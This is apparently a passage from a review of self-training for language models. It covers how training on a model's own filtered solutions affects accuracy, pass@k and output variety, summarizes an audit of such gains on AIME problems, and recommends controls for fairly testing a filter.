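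For example, suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 3%, and training changes these rates to 30% and 0.5%. Average pass@8 rises from 39% to 49% because the model solves the first problem more reliably, but average pass@64 falls from 93% to 64% because it has almost stopped solving the second.

This did not show up in the training data. The number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05 between rounds, even as the trained model solved fewer tasks within 64 tries. Varied training data doesn't guarantee varied output, so a developer has to test the variety of the model's output directly.

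Strozzi cautions that the result comes from one model, one small programming language and two rounds. Each round also used only its own data, so the second round did not reinforce what the model had learned earlier. Zhou and colleagues kept reference projects and found no such loss. After three rounds, their model launched at least one game for all 25 test briefs within 32 tries, compared with 84% of briefs before. On the four briefs where the starting model had failed all 32 times, they estimate that it would need 25 to 35 tries to match one try by the trained model. Even on those briefs, training may have made rare successes common rather than created a new ability.

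#### Harder problems

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* compares training on answers the model judges itself with training on answers checked against a key, over several rounds. The task is a puzzle about a group of people, some of whom always tell the truth while the rest always lie, and the model must work out who is who. The paper trains a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on puzzles about two or three people, then tests it on puzzles with up to eight.

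When the model served as its own judge, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% over three rounds. These are the best results among four thresholds for the model's own verdicts. In the third round, the other three thresholds gave lower accuracy than the best second-round model. Using the answer key instead in the second round raised accuracy to 53.2%. On the hardest puzzles, which involve six to eight people, second-round accuracy was 20.3% with self-judging and 30.2% with the key, so a better verifier helped even on puzzles harder than those in the training data.

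The paper also reports that one round of self-judged training improved pass@1 but left pass@32 largely unchanged. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma came much closer to the result of training with the answer key. It reached 52.8% by revising its own failed solutions and training on the improvements, compared with 53.6% for one round with the key.

Sharpening doesn't explain every gain. Lee and colleagues' models learned to add far longer numbers than they could at first, because becoming reliable at one length let them solve problems at the next. Repeating the loop on a fixed set of problems gives a model less opportunity to improve this way.

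### The *Phantom Gains* audit

The August 2026 audit by Xu and colleagues is the most careful attempt to separate new ability from reliability. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B for three rounds, each with 256 new mathematics problems and at most one solution per problem. All the copies saw the same problems, and all but one, which used reinforcement learning, trained on similar numbers of solutions. One copy trained on solutions that agreed with a majority vote, another on solutions that matched an answer key, and another on correct solutions from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model. No copy trained on a random sample of its own solutions, so the audit compares filters with each other but can't show what filtering adds.

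The test set was 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions, on which the untrained model's accuracy was about 18%. Xu and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem from each model. They evaluated the untrained model eleven times, for a baseline of 1,408 samples per problem. For 22 of the problems, at most five of those samples were correct.

| Training solutions | Change in accuracy, in points | Rarely solved problems that improved, of 22 |
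|---|---|---|
| Its own, chosen by vote (three seeds) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Its own, matching the answer key | +1.8 | 2 |
| Larger model's, matching the answer key (three seeds) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| Its own, with the vote as a reinforcement-learning reward | +1.6 | 1 |
| None | – | 0 |

A problem counted as improved only if the increase passed a statistical test that corrected for the number of problems. The untrained model showed no improvements under the same test in any of the eleven evaluations.

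The larger model's solutions helped with problems that the small model rarely solved, while the small model's own solutions hardly helped with them. Training on the larger model's solutions also helped more overall, but that doesn't fully explain this gain, because the training multiplied the odds of solving a rarely solved problem by nearly seven times as much as it did for other problems. Xu and colleagues describe the comparison as changing only the source of the filter, but the larger model also wrote the solutions. So the result is stronger evidence about the effect of which model writes the solutions than about how to filter them.

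The evidence is weaker for problems the model had never solved, because there were only ten. Across all runs, the larger model's solutions improved results on five of them and the small model's own solutions improved results on two, a difference that could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues therefore claim a difference on problems the model rarely solved but not on those it never solved. Their training was also short, and longer training might bring more improvement.

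#### Solved problems that training broke

To look for losses, Xu and colleagues collected 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They counted a problem as solved if at least half of 128 samples were correct. To avoid counting small fluctuations, they changed a problem's status only when the share of correct samples rose to at least 59% or fell below 41%.

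| Training solutions | Newly solved | No longer solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, matching the answer key | 149 | 106 | 55.0% → 60.6% |
| Its own, chosen by vote | 145 | 88 | 55.0% → 59.0% |
| None | 10 | 8 | – |

Average accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points, but training made the model worse at about a hundred problems it could solve before. More than half of these drops in solve rate were larger than any change Xu and colleagues saw in the untrained model. The problems were chosen to be sensitive to change, so the counts overstate how much a model would lose on an ordinary test. On 200 problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, training made the model worse at one or two.

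The vote's accuracy reached 60.5% after two rounds and then fell to 59.0%, so stopping earlier would have made it more accurate. The number of broken problems, meanwhile, grew from 33 to 59 and then 88.

#### Seven measurement errors

The untrained model also revealed errors in the measurements. In each of these cases, a developer without the right control would have drawn a false conclusion:

| Measurement | False conclusion | What corrected it |
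|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem at temperature 0 | An untrained model lost 9 of 200 problems and gained 6 | Many samples per problem |
| Counting a problem as new if it goes from no correct samples to at least one | An untrained model learned 7 of 25 new problems | Testing the untrained model twice |
| A fixed limit on answer length | The larger model's solutions did the most damage | Recording how many answers hit the limit |
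| A pilot with 112 problems | Two methods do equal damage | Calculating the required size first |
| One training seed | The vote breaks fewer problems than the answer key | Two more seeds, which reversed the order |
| Ten harmful requests | Training made the model ten points less likely to refuse | Fifty requests |
| Testing the untrained model only twice | Requiring two correct samples removes all false gains | 110 comparisons, which gave a 5.8% false-gain rate |

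The second error is easy to make because rare successes look like new ability. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128 tries and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in another 128. A developer who saw no successes in the first run and one in the second would conclude that the model had learned to solve the problem.

The third error affected the student of the larger model. The student began to write long answers in the larger model's style, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. Unfinished answers counted as wrong, so the change in style looked like a loss of ability.

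Signals from the training data can also be misleading. When Xu and colleagues used the vote as a reinforcement-learning reward on the harder training problems, the model collapsed into endless repetition with all three seeds. In one round of one run, the vote's accuracy on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the share of test answers hitting the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

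### A fair test of a filter

These results suggest a procedure for a developer who wants to know whether a filter helps:

1. Sample all candidates from one starting model. Build one training set from candidates that pass the filter and another from candidates chosen at random. Use the same problems, the same number of solutions per problem and the same number of training steps. If the filter leaves too few solutions, repeat accepted ones to fill the set. Report separately what happens when each model trains on everything its filter accepts, because that is closer to normal use.

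2. Train each version with at least three seeds, and more if the expected difference is small. Strozzi's first run seemed to show gains speeding up on the hard tasks, but the average over four runs showed them slowing down. With eight seeds and 470 test problems, Zhou and colleagues could measure a one-point difference to within about half a point.

3. Evaluate the untrained model several times in exactly the same way as the trained ones. Any apparent change between these runs is noise, and a claimed gain should be clearly larger. Xu and colleagues found that four evaluations were too few to estimate the rate of false gains on rarely solved problems, while nine gave stable results.

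4. Sample many answers per test problem and report pass@1 alongside pass@k for a large k, such as 64. A test that stops at pass@8 would have missed the loss of variety in Strozzi's model. Choose the sampling temperature and the number of rounds on separate problems, and record how many answers are cut off or unreadable.

5. Include kinds of problem that are absent from the training data, as Zhou and colleagues did by holding out four types of game. Where possible, use problems published after the model's original training, because the model may have memorised older ones.

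6. If the test covers several rounds, keep the amount of data constant or include a version trained on the same amount from the earlier model. Compare the result with a single round that uses the same total number of samples. Also measure something that the filter doesn't check. For the video games, this would be the share of projects that do what the brief asks, which grew far more slowly than the share that launch.
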